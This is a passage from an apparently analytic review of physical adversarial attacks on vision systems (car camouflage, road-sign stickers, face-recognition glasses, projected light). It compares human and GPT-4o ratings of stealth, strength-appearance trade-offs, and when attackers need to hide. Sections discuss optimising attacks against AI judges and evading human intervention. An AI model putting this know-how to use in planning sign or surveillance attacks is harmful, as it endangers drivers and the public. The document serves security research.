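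People also rated TPA above NAP this time, while GPT-4o rated NAP above TPA. Both reversed their earlier order, so they still disagreed. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from the human ratings, which change with the set of pictures people see. Neither correlation is precise, but 0.76 is probably a better estimate of what another researcher would get with this prompt, because nobody chose the prompt to fit those ratings.

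### Which way GPT-4o's errors go

*SCOOTER* compared GPT-4o with a much larger group of people. It tested digital attacks, and participants judged whether a picture looked modified, not whether it looked natural. The researchers turned the participants' instructions into a prompt, gave the model one picture at a time, and asked it to rate each one on the same scale from −2 to +2, where higher means more real.

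| Attack | People's average | GPT-4o's average | Share that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| DA | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | +0.50 | 29% |

GPT-4o caught at least 88% of the pictures from four of the attacks. It did much worse on ACA and AdvPP, which both use diffusion models to redraw the picture. For AdvPP, people's answers leaned towards "modified", while GPT-4o's leaned towards "real".

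The real photographs help to explain this. GPT-4o gave them an average of 1.81 and rated 96% of them as real, while people in the same experiment were much less sure, with averages that never rose above 1.03. Because GPT-4o flagged at most 4% of real photographs, its 29% detection rate for AdvPP still corresponds to a d′ of at least about 1.2. So it could tell many of these pictures from real ones but rarely called a picture modified.

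In both studies, GPT-4o's errors mostly made attacks look better hidden than people found them. This is a serious weakness in a judge because it favors researchers who want to show that their attack is stealthy. GPT-4o is more useful for identifying attacks that are not stealthy. All four attacks that it consistently flagged were also obvious to people, but the one it mostly passed was far from passing with people.

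*SCOOTER* recommends using an AI model as a preliminary screen. Having the model score about 3,000 pictures costs roughly $5, compared with about $293 for a full human study, so researchers could use it to discard weak designs and spend their money on testing the rest with people.

### Newer models as judges

Two papers from 2026 use later OpenAI models in the same role. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a new patch of curved lines that makes AI models misdescribe a person seen by an infrared camera. GPT-5 rated the naturalness of the altered images out of 5. The new patch scored 2.25 to 2.37, depending on the model attacked, and three earlier infrared attacks scored 2.04 to 2.26.

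Clean images scored only 3.26, most likely because software had made them from ordinary photographs, so they may look strange to begin with. Compared with this control, every attack lowered the score by about a point. The new patch never beat its best rival by more than 0.15 points, and without human ratings there is no way to know whether people would notice a difference that small.

Hu and colleagues use the AI judge's score "only as a perceptual sanity check" and didn't optimise for it. They say that larger tests with people and checks on the judge's sensitivity are still to come. The sensitivity checks matter because Xie and colleagues changed GPT-4o's correlation with people from 0.60 to 0.93 just by rewording the prompt.

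In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from people and from GPT-6.1 Sol. Their attack recolours the inside of a familiar logo but keeps its outline, and it targets models that use visible and infrared images together. People and GPT-6.1 Sol both rated the logos as more natural than the rival attacks, in visible and in infrared images. The human result also held within each gender group.

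Collecting both kinds of rating is better practice, but the paper doesn't report how closely they matched. Agreement on the winner is a weak test when one attack is a recognisable logo and most of the others are patches, because almost any sensible judge would pick the logo. Comparing the two sets of ratings picture by picture, including among the logos, would provide stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues also placed the logos on the images digitally and left physical tests for later, so the ratings don't cover a printed logo on cloth.

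### Optimising against the judge

Except for UYE, the attacks above were designed without using the judge's scores. If a researcher puts the judge's score into the attack's appearance term, the optimisation searches for patterns that score well, whether or not people would agree with the score. Most judges are also neural networks, and adversarial attacks search for inputs that make neural networks go wrong, so a pattern could fool the judge in the same way as it fools the detector.

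UYE's optimiser needs to know how each small change of colour would affect GPT-4o's naturalness score, but GPT-4o's interface doesn't provide this. Xie and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o score 5,000 pictures and trained a ResNet-101 network, the "perception evaluator", to reproduce its scores. They used the evaluator to steer the camouflage towards higher naturalness, then had GPT-4o grade the finished designs. Any quirk in GPT-4o's naturalness scoring that the evaluator learned would be rewarded during both optimisation and grading.

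The team tried the optimisation with and without the evaluator. In the version with no penalty for straying from the background, adding the evaluator raised GPT-4o's score from 3.78 to 6.32. Attention on the car, as measured by DeepGaze, which predicts where people will look in a picture, hardly changed (0.395 to 0.393).

This could mean that the evaluator produced patterns that suit GPT-4o without being any less eye-catching to people. But the two measures could also differ because a pattern can become more natural without drawing less attention. Human ratings of these versions would show which explanation is right, but Xie and colleagues don't report any.

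The scores for unpainted vehicles are a clearer warning. GPT-4o gave an unpainted car 5.23 and UYE 5.86. For a toy truck photographed outdoors, it gave the plain version 4.89 and UYE 6.07. In PAN, by contrast, people rated a clean car more than a point higher than any attack. Exploiting the evaluator can't fully explain GPT-4o's scores, because a simple background-matching pattern made without the evaluator also beat the unpainted car in the simulator, with 5.60. GPT-4o may be scoring how well a car blends in rather than how normal it looks. The study can't settle this because its volunteers didn't rate the unpainted car.

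DeepGaze ranked these cars differently. It predicted that people would look more at the UYE car than at the unpainted one (0.360 against 0.244) or any of the four competing designs that took appearance into account. So for the same designs, two AI models used to approximate human perception gave conflicting results about whether UYE is less noticeable than an ordinary car.

The volunteers' ratings support part of the claim. UYE got 6.02, far above the four attacks designed mainly for strength, which got between 2.42 and 4.80. But DAC, an earlier camouflage designed without GPT-4o's scores, got 6.13. A gap of 0.11 among 20 volunteers means little, so people probably found the two about equally natural. GPT-4o, however, put UYE 0.75 points ahead of DAC, as one would expect if the optimisation had raised GPT-4o's score more than it raised the naturalness.

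Li and colleagues tested DPA more directly by adding its predicted naturalness to the optimisation of an existing attack, DAS, at three different weights. They showed the results to 11 people who had not taken part in PAN. The lowest weight made no detectable difference (p = 0.874), but the middle weight raised people's ratings by 18.93% (p < 0.001). So optimising an attack with a judge's scores can make it look better to people who had no part in training the judge.

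The evidence for the highest weight on DPA is weaker. The paper gives the same 18.93% gain, which may be a copying error, and reports p < 0.05, but the published test statistic corresponds to p of about 0.053. If more weight on DPA doesn't improve people's ratings further, the optimiser may have started to exploit DPA's errors, although 11 people are too few to tell. Even the improved versions averaged no more than about 2.6 out of 5, and the session included no clean car for comparison. The team lists making DPA more robust to adversarial attacks as future work.

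A proper test would have new participants rate three things in the same session: the attack optimised without the judge, the attack optimised with it, and a clean object. Researchers could then compare the rise in the judge's score with the rise in people's ratings. If the judge's score rose by two points and people's ratings by half a point, on scales matched using ordinary pictures, most of the judge's gain would be an artefact. Li and colleagues report the gain in people's ratings but not in DPA's score, so their study provides only half of this comparison. Grading with a different model from the one used in the optimisation would also help, but it can't replace people, since models trained on similar data may share errors.

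### Is a model's score evidence about a passer-by?

Even a model that matched human ratings perfectly would only predict how natural people say a picture looks when asked. DPA also learned only from the ratings of PAN's young campus participants, so however accurate it becomes, it can't show how a road worker would react.

General models have no such sample behind them, so it is unclear whose reactions their scores describe. Asking GPT-4o three times and averaging, as Xie and colleagues did, measures how much the model varies between runs, not how much people differ. Those differences can be crucial, because if thousands of people walk past a sign and one in a hundred finds it suspicious enough to report, the average rating will still look excellent. DPA at least predicts a spread of ratings, so researchers could check whether it gets the share of 1s and 2s right.

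The prompt can also put the model in a different position from a passer-by. For UYE, GPT-4o had instructions to look for a possibly camouflaged object before scoring, but a passer-by has no reason to look for one.

The infrared patch raises a different problem because GPT-5 scored the thermal camera's image. In the physical test, Hu and colleagues stuck the patch to an inner garment and covered it with an outer one. People nearby would see an ordinary jacket, while someone watching the infrared feed would see the patch clearly. GPT-5's score could only be relevant to the person watching the feed, and a separate test would be needed for passers-by.

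To test whether a model's score predicts what people do in the street, researchers could put artifacts with a wide range of scores into videos or a driving simulator, along with ordinary objects. Participants would do some other task without knowing what the study was about, and researchers would check whether the low-scoring objects are the ones that people notice, describe as tampered with or react to. The umbrella study that showed 200 people a video of a crowd is close to this design and already includes ordinary umbrellas, so adding a model's scores would take little extra work. The driving studies give some reason to expect a weak link, since people rated visibly attacked road signs as just as readable as clean ones, and in virtual reality the signs that looked most abnormal didn't lead to the most takeovers.

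## How much attack strength does an ordinary appearance cost?

A good score for an attack's appearance, whether from people or an AI model, means little on its own, because an artifact that fools nothing can look ordinary. A useful claim of stealth therefore needs measurements of both how well the artifact fools the target model and how ordinary it looks. Improving one usually worsens the other, since any rule about appearance excludes some of the patterns an attacker could otherwise use. On digital pictures and in simulators, the newest attacks seem to lose little strength by looking ordinary. The few tests on printed objects show much less favourable results.

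### One method gives many results

An attack method's strength and appearance both vary with its stealth weight, patch size and starting picture. Each choice of these settings gives one measurement of strength and one of appearance, and the pairs together form a curve.

Xie and colleagues published part of such a curve for UYE, their car camouflage. They varied the weight δ, which keeps the pattern close to a design that matches the background, and the weight λ, which favors patterns that a network predicts GPT-4o will judge natural. The table gives average precision (AP), averaged over three object detectors, so a lower number means a stronger attack. An unpainted car has an AP of 0.586.

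| δ | λ | Average AP | GPT-4o's naturalness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 3.78 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.198 | 6.32 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.287 | 6.45 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0.281 | 4.63 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.205 | 5.86 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 0.366 | 5.57 |
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 0.434 | 5.57 |

With δ at zero, raising λ to 0.1 improved GPT-4o's score by 2.5 points and weakened the attack by about a fifth. Doubling λ to 0.2 weakened the attack by nearly as much again but improved the score by only another 0.13 points.

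Raising the weight λ doesn't always weaken the attack. With δ at 10⁻⁴, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 made the camouflage both stronger and more natural, so the version with λ at 0 was a weak baseline.

Xie and colleagues chose δ = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1 as the best balance, but the version with no δ is slightly better on both measures in the table. The version they chose is stronger against two of the three detectors, YOLOv8 (0.218 versus 0.280) and GroundingDINO (0.120 versus 0.144), and the gaze predictor DeepGaze predicts that people will look at it less. The best setting therefore depends on the detector and on the measure of appearance. Of these versions, they report human ratings only for the one they chose.

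### Comparing single results from two papers

The first and third rows of that table come from the same method at different settings. If one team had published only the first row and another only the third, readers would see a strong, garish attack and a weaker, natural-looking one, and might wrongly credit the second team with a better way of hiding attacks.

Attack strength also depends on the detector being attacked. *Diff-NAT*, by Yan, Zou and colleagues, uses an image generator to make patches that hide people from detectors. The patch made for YOLOv2 cut that detector's AP to 4.37% but left YOLOv3's at 50.97%, so an abstract could give either figure as the attack's strength.

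The same attack on the same kind of car can give different results in different papers. For PAN, Li and colleagues rebuilt the CAMOU attack by training it in their own simulator, and it lowered recognition accuracy from 77.33% to 41.73%. The earlier DAS paper used CAMOU's published pattern without retraining it, and accuracy fell only from 73.51% to 48.93%. A new attack would look much stronger compared with the DAS version of CAMOU than with the PAN version.

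Ratings also vary between studies. Xie and colleagues used the same kind of questionnaire in two studies, but people rated the LAP camouflage 5.38 for naturalness in the first and 3.65 in the second. That drop is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

A fair comparison has to use the same models, scenes and raters for every method. It should also include several settings of each method, because the best method may depend on how much appearance matters.

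### Measured curves

PAN comes close to measuring this tradeoff for painted cars. Li and colleagues plotted naturalness ratings against how often each attack fooled ResNet-152, a recognition network that was not used to design any of the attacks. In general, the more natural pictures fooled it less often. But some viewing conditions made an attack both more natural and more effective, so the curve depends partly on camera position.

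Among the five attacks, looking more ordinary meant losing little strength. In a separate test, the attacks reduced accuracy to 35.87% for DAS, 38.27% for MeshAdv, 40.80% for AdvCam, and 41.73% for both CAMOU and UPC. MeshAdv had the best ratings of the five and was also the second strongest. The large gap in ratings was between the attacks and a clean car, which people rated more than a point higher than MeshAdv.

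The same test included cars with an ordinary painted design, which lowered accuracy from 77.33% to 66.75%. This drop was at least a quarter as large as the one each attack caused. A study that compares an attack only with a clean car counts the effect of ordinary paint as part of the attack's strength.

Li and colleagues also compared two curves by optimising DAS at several weights, with and without their naturalness predictor, DPA. The best version with DPA was 2.70% stronger than the original DAS and also more natural. It was 8.65% more natural and 11.21% stronger than the most natural version without DPA.

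This is better evidence than a comparison with the original alone, because the original setting might have been a poor one. But the gains in strength may be noise, because the success rates of all versions ranged only from about 55% to 62% and the team ran no statistical test on the trade-off, since matching the attacks for strength would have taken too much computing. All these results come from simulated cars.

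*Adversarial Wear and Tear* shows a steadier trade-off for imitation damage on road signs. As the researchers increased the damage, the attack worked more often and SSIM fell, averaging about 0.75 to 0.78 at the final setting. The human raters saw only the attack at that setting, so their ratings cover just one point on the curve.

That point can still be compared with other attacks from the same study. Each success rate below is an average over eight recognition networks on one of two sets of signs.

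| Attack | Success, first set | Success, second set | People's rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWT (imitation damage) | 91.41% | 93.32% | 3.66 |
| RFLA (reflected light) | 86.51% | 85.36% | not rated |
| AdvShadow | 81.40% | 73.47% | 1.66 |
| AdvLaser | 70.05% | 59.74% | 2.17 |

AdvWT beat AdvShadow and AdvLaser on both strength and appearance. RFLA came closest to AdvWT in strength, but the researchers left it out of the human study, so we don't know whether AdvWT would also have beaten it on appearance. In a further test, the researchers made attacks against one network and tried them on the other seven. RFLA was slightly stronger when they started from ResNet-18 (54.12% versus 51.18% on the first set of signs), but AdvWT was stronger when they started from any other network.

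The attack strength of the stained road patch from the driving studies hardly changes with its appearance. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested each stealth weight in 80 scenarios built from recorded drives.

| Stealth weight (λ) | Success rate | Average time to success | Average pixel change (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² (faintest stains) | 97.5% | 0.903 s | 0.018 |
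| 10⁻³ | 100% | 0.887 s | 0.033 |
| 10⁻⁴ (densest stains) | 100% | 0.886 s | 0.071 |

Making the stains four times as strong made the attack succeed in only two more of the 80 scenarios, and 17 milliseconds sooner. The two fainter versions also prompted about as few takeovers as a plain patch, so the attacker seems to give up very little attack strength for the better appearance.

The patch's size probably explains much of this. The versions in the table were 24 to 36 metres long. At λ = 10⁻³, the success rate was 100% for 36 metres, 82.50% for 18 metres and 66.25% for 12 metres. (The published rate for 24 metres, 90.75%, isn't possible with 80 scenarios and may be a misprint.) When nearly every attack succeeds, the success rate can hide how much weaker a pattern is, and faint stains might lower the rate much more on a 12-metre patch. Length also affects appearance, since a long strip of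 new asphalt is presumably harder to overlook than a short one.

### Which methods lose on both counts?

One way to read a table comparing attacks is to cross out every method that another beats on both strength and appearance, since no attacker would choose it if the table were right. The remaining methods show how much strength attackers still have to give up for an ordinary appearance.

The main comparison by Xie and colleagues suits this question because they tested all the attacks on the same simulated cars and had 20 volunteers rate them. The strength column gives the average AP across four detectors, which is 0.559 for an unpainted car.

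| Camouflage | Average AP (lower is stronger) | People's rating | Beaten on both counts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UYE | 0.188 | 6.02 | none |
| FCA | 0.211 | 3.73 | UYE |
| DAS | 0.225 | 2.55 | UYE, FCA |
| TPA | 0.296 | 4.80 | UYE |
| DAC | 0.314 | 6.13 | none |
| CAMOU | 0.320 | 2.42 | UYE, FCA, DAS, TPA, DAC |
| UPC | 0.397 | 5.83 | UYE, DAC |
| NAP | 0.433 | 3.50 | UYE, FCA, TPA, DAC, UPC |
| LAP | 0.503 | 3.65 | UYE, FCA, TPA, DAC, UPC |

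Only UYE and DAC remain, and DAC remains only because its naturalness ratings are negligibly higher than UYE's. If people find the two equally natural, only UYE remains, because its attack is much stronger.

If UYE were excluded, no attack would beat FCA, TPA or DAC on both strength and naturalness. Switching from FCA to DAC would gain 2.4 points of naturalness but lose about 30% of the attack's effect. UYE appears to avoid this trade-off, since it is stronger than FCA and about as natural as DAC.

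The result depends a little on the detector. DAS is stronger than UYE against Faster R-CNN (0.120 versus 0.137), and FCA is very slightly stronger than UYE against YOLOv8 (0.212 versus 0.218). The result may depend more on how the researchers used the competing methods. They covered a whole car with ready-made LAP and NAP patterns, which may be unfair to NAP in particular, because it was designed as a patch.

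Xie and colleagues also combine strength and appearance into one score, with equal weight for each, which hides the trade-off. The unpainted car isn't an attack, but it scores 0.404, better than LAP or NAP. The score also depends on which methods are in the table, because the researchers rescale each measure between the best and worst entries.

The results of their printed test were very different. The team covered a toy truck in printed paper, photographed it on asphalt and ran two of the detectors on the photographs. GPT-4o judged the truck's appearance this time.

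| Toy truck | Average AP of two detectors | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.667 | 3.76 |
| FCA | 0.753 | 3.95 |
| TPA | 0.809 | 5.19 |
| DAC | 0.810 | 5.58 |
| UYE | 0.820 | 6.07 |
| No camouflage | 0.831 | 4.89 |

Of any two of the five attacks, the stronger one is less natural. UYE is the most natural and the weakest. In the simulator, it cut the average AP of these two detectors from 0.581 to 0.169, but on the truck only from 0.831 to 0.820. YOLOv8 detected the truck better with UYE (0.838) than without camouflage (0.739).

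A toy truck wrapped in printed paper is a rough substitute for a painted car, and the order of TPA and DAC depends on a difference of 0.001. But this is the study's only test of printed camouflage, and the loss of attack strength from an ordinary appearance, which had disappeared in the simulator, returned.

### The price of a starting picture

The subject an attacker chooses for a pattern can affect attack strength more than the stealth weight does. Yan and colleagues gave an image generator four fixed descriptions and optimised each resulting picture against YOLOv3. The detector's AP was 24.24% for a dog, 25.35% for an astronaut riding a horse, 53.88% for a cat on a windowsill and 60.11% for a sunflower field.

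The dog and sunflower patches differ by 36 points, whereas the full Diff-NAT method (22.87% against YOLOv3) and the best competing natural-looking method (28.51%) differ by less than 6. The team appears to have made one patch per description, so some of the 36-point gap may be due to chance. The dog patch scored 56.53% at half the resolution, so a test at the lower resolution could have ranked the subjects differently.

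Diff-NAT avoids the problem by letting the optimisation change the description as well as the picture. A patch that starts as a picture of a dog may turn into something else that works better as an attack. However, the attacker gives up control over the subject, which affects whether the picture suits its surroundings. A patch that looks natural as an image may still look odd on a particular coat or wall.

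Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues ran into the same problem when they looked for a disguise that a self-driving system would take for a stop sign. A mountain scene gave poor results, so they switched to a red camellia, which resembles a stop sign in colour and general shape. They give no figures for the mountain scene, so it is unclear how much weaker that attack was.

The flower probably worked better because it needed less changing. But a starting picture closer to the target is also more likely to remind people of the target, which a disguise is supposed to avoid. The disguise term in the optimisation wouldn't detect this, because it measures distance from the original flower, not whether anyone sees a stop sign.

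### Is the cost shrinking?

On digital pictures, an inconspicuous patch can fool a classifier almost as often as a loud one. Dutta and Zhang made a patch that their 28 participants rarely spotted, and it fooled ResNet-50 into giving the chosen label in 99.5% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 100% for a loud patch called LaVAN. Inside the patch area, the new patch had an SSIM of 0.94, compared with 0.01 for LaVAN. On pictures of faces, the new patch succeeded 94.53% of the time against the same kind of network, a few percentage points less often than the loud patches.

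Larger patches made this attack stronger and harder to see, since the changes could spread over a wider area. The success rate rose from 72.2% for a patch covering 2% of the picture to 99.4% for one covering 14%. On a real object, a larger sticker would normally be more noticeable.

An ordinary appearance can even make an attack stronger if the target has a defence. Dutta and Zhang tested SAC, a defence that looks for patches and removes them. It cut the success rate of the well-known "toaster" patch to 2.7%, while the new patch succeeded every time. The researchers made all the patches without accounting for SAC, so an attacker who planned for it might do better with a conspicuous one.

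Dutta and Zhang tested these near-invisible patches only digitally. The patches they printed started from a picture of a sticker and worked 70% of the time. The printed patches were more visible than the digital ones and succeeded less often, even though their test was easier. Any wrong label counted as a success for them, whereas the digital patches had to produce a chosen label.

Ji and colleagues reached success rates of up to 90% with patches that follow the edges of traffic signs and leave the numbers and symbols uncovered. They found that a wider border generally made the attack stronger, and chose the width by looking at sample pictures. Their method penalised the average colour difference between the patch and the sign only when it exceeded 12. By their own scale, a difference of 10 or more is clearly noticeable, but they say a stricter limit would have lowered the success rate.

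Diff-NAT improves on earlier natural-looking patches in most of its tests. But its main results leave out conspicuous patches, so they don't show how much attack strength a patch still loses by looking natural.

The claim that Diff-NAT patches look more natural also rests on small differences for most of them. Each of 45 people picked the four most natural of 16 patches, so an average patch would get 25% of the possible votes. The Diff-NAT patch for YOLOv3 got 75.56%, but the other five Diff-NAT patches got between 26.67% and 37.78%, and the best patch from another method also got 37.78%.

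The table shows which of these results come from printed objects and from people.

| Work | Strength on printed objects | Appearance judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta and Zhang | 70%, with visible stickers | Yes, but on the digital patches |
| Ji and colleagues | Signs on A4 paper, photographed with a phone | No, four computed scores |
| Yan and colleagues | Example photographs, no success rate | Yes, on pictures of the patches alone |
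| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | No, a driving simulator | No, distance from the flower picture |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes, on a toy truck | Yes, but on simulated cars |
| *Adversarial Wear and Tear* | Example photographs of one sign, no success rate | Yes, on generated pictures |
| Sato and colleagues | Steering angles on a paper road at 1:12 scale | Yes, on pictures with the patch added digitally |

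None of these studies had people rate the same printed objects used to measure attack strength. Attacks that stay on a screen now lose less strength by looking ordinary, and the newest methods come within a few points of conspicuous patches. For printed objects, the closest thing to a measurement is the toy truck, on which the more natural patterns were also weaker.

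## When does an attacker need to go unnoticed?

Printed artifacts still seem to work less well as attacks when they look ordinary. That loss is worth accepting only if a conspicuous artifact would fail. Researchers who design stealthy attacks usually assume it would, because someone would notice it and step in. Whether they are right depends on who is around, what those people are there to do, and how long the artifact has to last. In some settings, nobody could stop even a very conspicuous attack.

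### The argument for stealth

Spelled out, the argument has four premises, much like the steps a driver goes through before taking over:

1. Someone who is able to intervene sees the artifact.
2. That person notices it.
3. They take it for tampering.
4. They act before the attack does its harm.

A visible attack gets stopped only if all four hold, so the chance of being stopped is a product:

P(stopped) = P(seen) × P(noticed, if seen) × P(taken for tampering, if noticed) × P(acts in time, if taken for tampering)

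Suppose, for illustration, that these are 90%, 50%, 30% and 50%. The attack is then stopped about 7% of the time. A disguise that halved the chance of noticing would reduce this to about 3%. But if the disguise also cut the attack's success against the model from 80% to 70%, its overall success rate would fall from about 75% to 68%. Hiding an artifact can therefore hurt the attacker if few people would have acted on it anyway.

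The more people pass an artifact, the more likely someone is to report it. If each passer-by independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a sticker, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people reports it is 63%. An artifact that has to stay up for weeks may therefore need a good disguise even if each observer is very unlikely to report it.

The premise about tampering is also a little too strict, because people may clean a sign or take over driving from an automated car without suspecting sabotage.

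### Where someone can step in

The argument that an attack needs to go unnoticed applies fairly well to an object left on a road. The object has to stay there until the right car comes, and many people pass it, most of whom could move it or report it. But removing the object only limits how long the attack lasts. The first car may arrive before anyone removes it, so a better disguise mostly gives the attacker more victims, or more time to wait for a particular one.

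In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues pointed out that someone could wear heavy makeup to evade face recognition in a bank's surveillance system, but bystanders might stare and the police could step in. They therefore wanted an attack that neither a person at the scene nor someone watching the camera feed would recognise as one. They call this "inconspicuous", but "unsuspicious" is closer, because their definition allows people to see the artifact as long as it seems natural.

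They valued such attacks partly because they would survive at least a cursory investigation and the wearer could explain them away. In their example, a shopper wants to avoid a store's face recognition. If the software fails to recognise her, she can plausibly blame an error or chance, since software makes mistakes and people wear glasses.

This kind of disguise still protects the wearer after someone has noticed it, which most forms of stealth don't. Requiring it also rules out some attacks that work in ways people can't see. Sharif and colleagues discuss earlier glasses that hid the wearer's face from detection software by shining near-infrared light, but describe them as neither inconspicuous nor deniable. People can't see the infrared light, but they could see the lamps, which the wearer would have to explain.

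A naturalness rating doesn't measure deniability, because participants judge the object before anything has gone wrong. A guard who has just seen the system fail will be more suspicious of the same glasses.

### Where nobody can

The argument that an attack must go unnoticed fails if nobody present could intervene. Driverless taxis have no driver to take over, and Waymo's were already giving more than 150,000 rides a week in March 2025, according to UC Irvine (2025). A passenger may happen to see a sign but has no duty to watch the road. That leaves pedestrians, other drivers and road crews, who would have to recognise a danger to somebody else's car. The takeover rates from the driving studies don't apply to this case. Similarly, many cameras feed software that nobody supervises in real time.

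Projected light may be gone before anyone can act. Fang and colleagues call such attacks "non-invasive" because the attacker attaches nothing to the object. They argue that people easily overlook the light because it resembles natural effects, whereas black and white stickers on a stop sign are not stealthy enough. Their claim about light is doubtful, since people in the *Adversarial Wear and Tear* study rated pictures of laser and shadow attacks as far less realistic than real signs. But a low rating hardly matters if the light is on only while one car passes. A pedestrian who finds it strange has a few seconds to work out its purpose, and nothing to remove afterwards. The attacker has more reason to hide the projector and its operator than to disguise the light.

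People looking directly at a scene cannot see the pattern in an infrared attack, but it may be obvious on the camera feed. These attacks are therefore best suited to cameras that nobody is watching. The attacker still has to disguise any visible device, such as Kühr and colleagues' fan.

### Does any attack have to be imperceptible?

In 2018, a group at Google and Princeton looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that people couldn't detect at all. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, report that they were unable to find a compelling one. They sorted attacks by what the attacker is allowed to present to the system, with an example of each:

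| Rule for the attacker | Example | What people have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from a given original | None found | That nothing has changed |
| Same content as a given original | Illegally streaming a boxing match | That the match is still watchable |
| Anything that isn't suspicious | Getting past guards and a face recognition watch list | That the person looks real and their face is mostly uncovered |
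| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam, malware | That the advertisement is readable (for malware, only that the program works) |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks faces | Nothing |

In these examples, the boxing fans are on the attacker's side and will put up with a cropped picture or a film of someone's television, while the guards are trying to catch the attacker. In both cases, it doesn't matter how much the input differs from an original.

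Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether an attacker would choose an adversarial pattern over something cruder. One of their examples is a licence plate that software misreads. A driver might want the plate to look normal in case the police pull the car over. But a person may review the photograph from a traffic camera, and would certainly do so if the software misread the plate. Gilmer and colleagues think a driver would prefer something that also defeats human reviewers, such as simulated mud or a clear spray sold to overexpose photographs of the plate.

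They accept that being harder to notice often helps attackers deny an attack more easily or use it for longer, but they claim this is a bonus rather than a requirement. They also call their examples sketches, written without full knowledge of the systems involved.

In the paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow partly disagrees with the others. He argues that research on small changes is useful basic science that may later matter for security. He also argues that the number of errors a model makes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that attackers can wait for a natural mistake.

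The 2018 argument is strong against requiring attacks to be imperceptible, which few physical attacks are anyway. It is much weaker against requiring an artifact to look natural or unsuspicious, because the guards in its own example make that necessary.

### What real attackers do

Most optimised patterns are made using gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would affect the model's error. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack working systems use simple tactics instead. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and harms, and found no real incident that was caused by adversarial examples.

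Apruzzese and colleagues also got data from a security company whose software detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the software could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers looked at a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that have been around for decades. They explain this with economics, since an attacker will choose the working method that takes the least money and effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

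At the end of their presentation, they ask again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, still relies on the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues in response to this claim that an attacker could run a similar search without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. So attackers may still use optimised patterns even if none of them computes a gradient.

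This evidence is mostly about software and doesn't directly show whether attackers need to hide. A phishing page has to convince the person it targets, so its maker must care how it looks, whereas the people who walk past an altered road sign are only bystanders. Still, in both cases, an attacker who won't pay for a sophisticated attack is unlikely to pay extra to improve its appearance unless someone would otherwise stop it.

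### Has anyone done this outside research?

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviews eight supposedly real-world attacks, drawn mainly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. One used a physical adversarial artifact, a printed sticker on a hat that stops software from recognising the wearer's face, but it was an academic demonstration. In the clearest case of criminals defeating face recognition, they used stolen photographs and deepfakes rather than a physical artifact to pass identity checks at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million.

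Neither this review nor the search by Apruzzese and colleagues found a documented case of anyone using a physical adversarial artifact to do harm. However, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, who gathered 32 AI security incidents of all kinds in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, note that few reports exist and that published ones omit crucial information about the company and the AI application.

An attack that nobody noticed wouldn't appear in any database. If a car misses a stop sign once, its maker will probably treat this as an ordinary error. A conspicuous patch still stuck to the sign after a crash would be much harder to overlook. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence that nobody is using conspicuous artifacts than that nobody is using well-hidden ones.

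### A stop sign

Many people who see a stop sign could respond to an attack on it, including drivers, pedestrians and road crews. But the driving studies suggest that a driver might not take over in time.

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that an attacker would bother putting a pattern on a sign. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing ones. The argument is good if the attacker only wants crashes at one junction, but weaker if the attacker wants self-driving cars to fail while everyone else drives normally. Human drivers would soon report a missing sign, but they have less reason to complain about stickers on a sign they can still read. In this case, keeping the sign readable protects the attacker best, and the stickers don't have to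 be subtle.

Another question is whether visible stickers work on the cars people own. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported success against a commercial system in 2019, using altered speed limit signs meant to be less perceptible to people. In a much broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented February 2025) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four car models, all from best-selling US brands. The team designed the stickers against publicly available detectors because the carmakers' own software is secret. UC Irvine, where most of the team worked, describes the stickers as swirling and multicoloured, so the attacks were not discreet.

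Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. One of those two used a method with a reported success rate under 20% on an unfamiliar model, so the laboratory figure was a poor guide to the result on the car. The failures probably weren't due to bad copies of the attacks, because the copies did about as well as the originals, or better, on the detectors used to design the attacks.

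Wang and colleagues suggest that a major reason is that the software in these cars keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the software might detect it, while a fake sign has to be detected only once.

If there are n such moments and the attack works at each with probability q, independently, then

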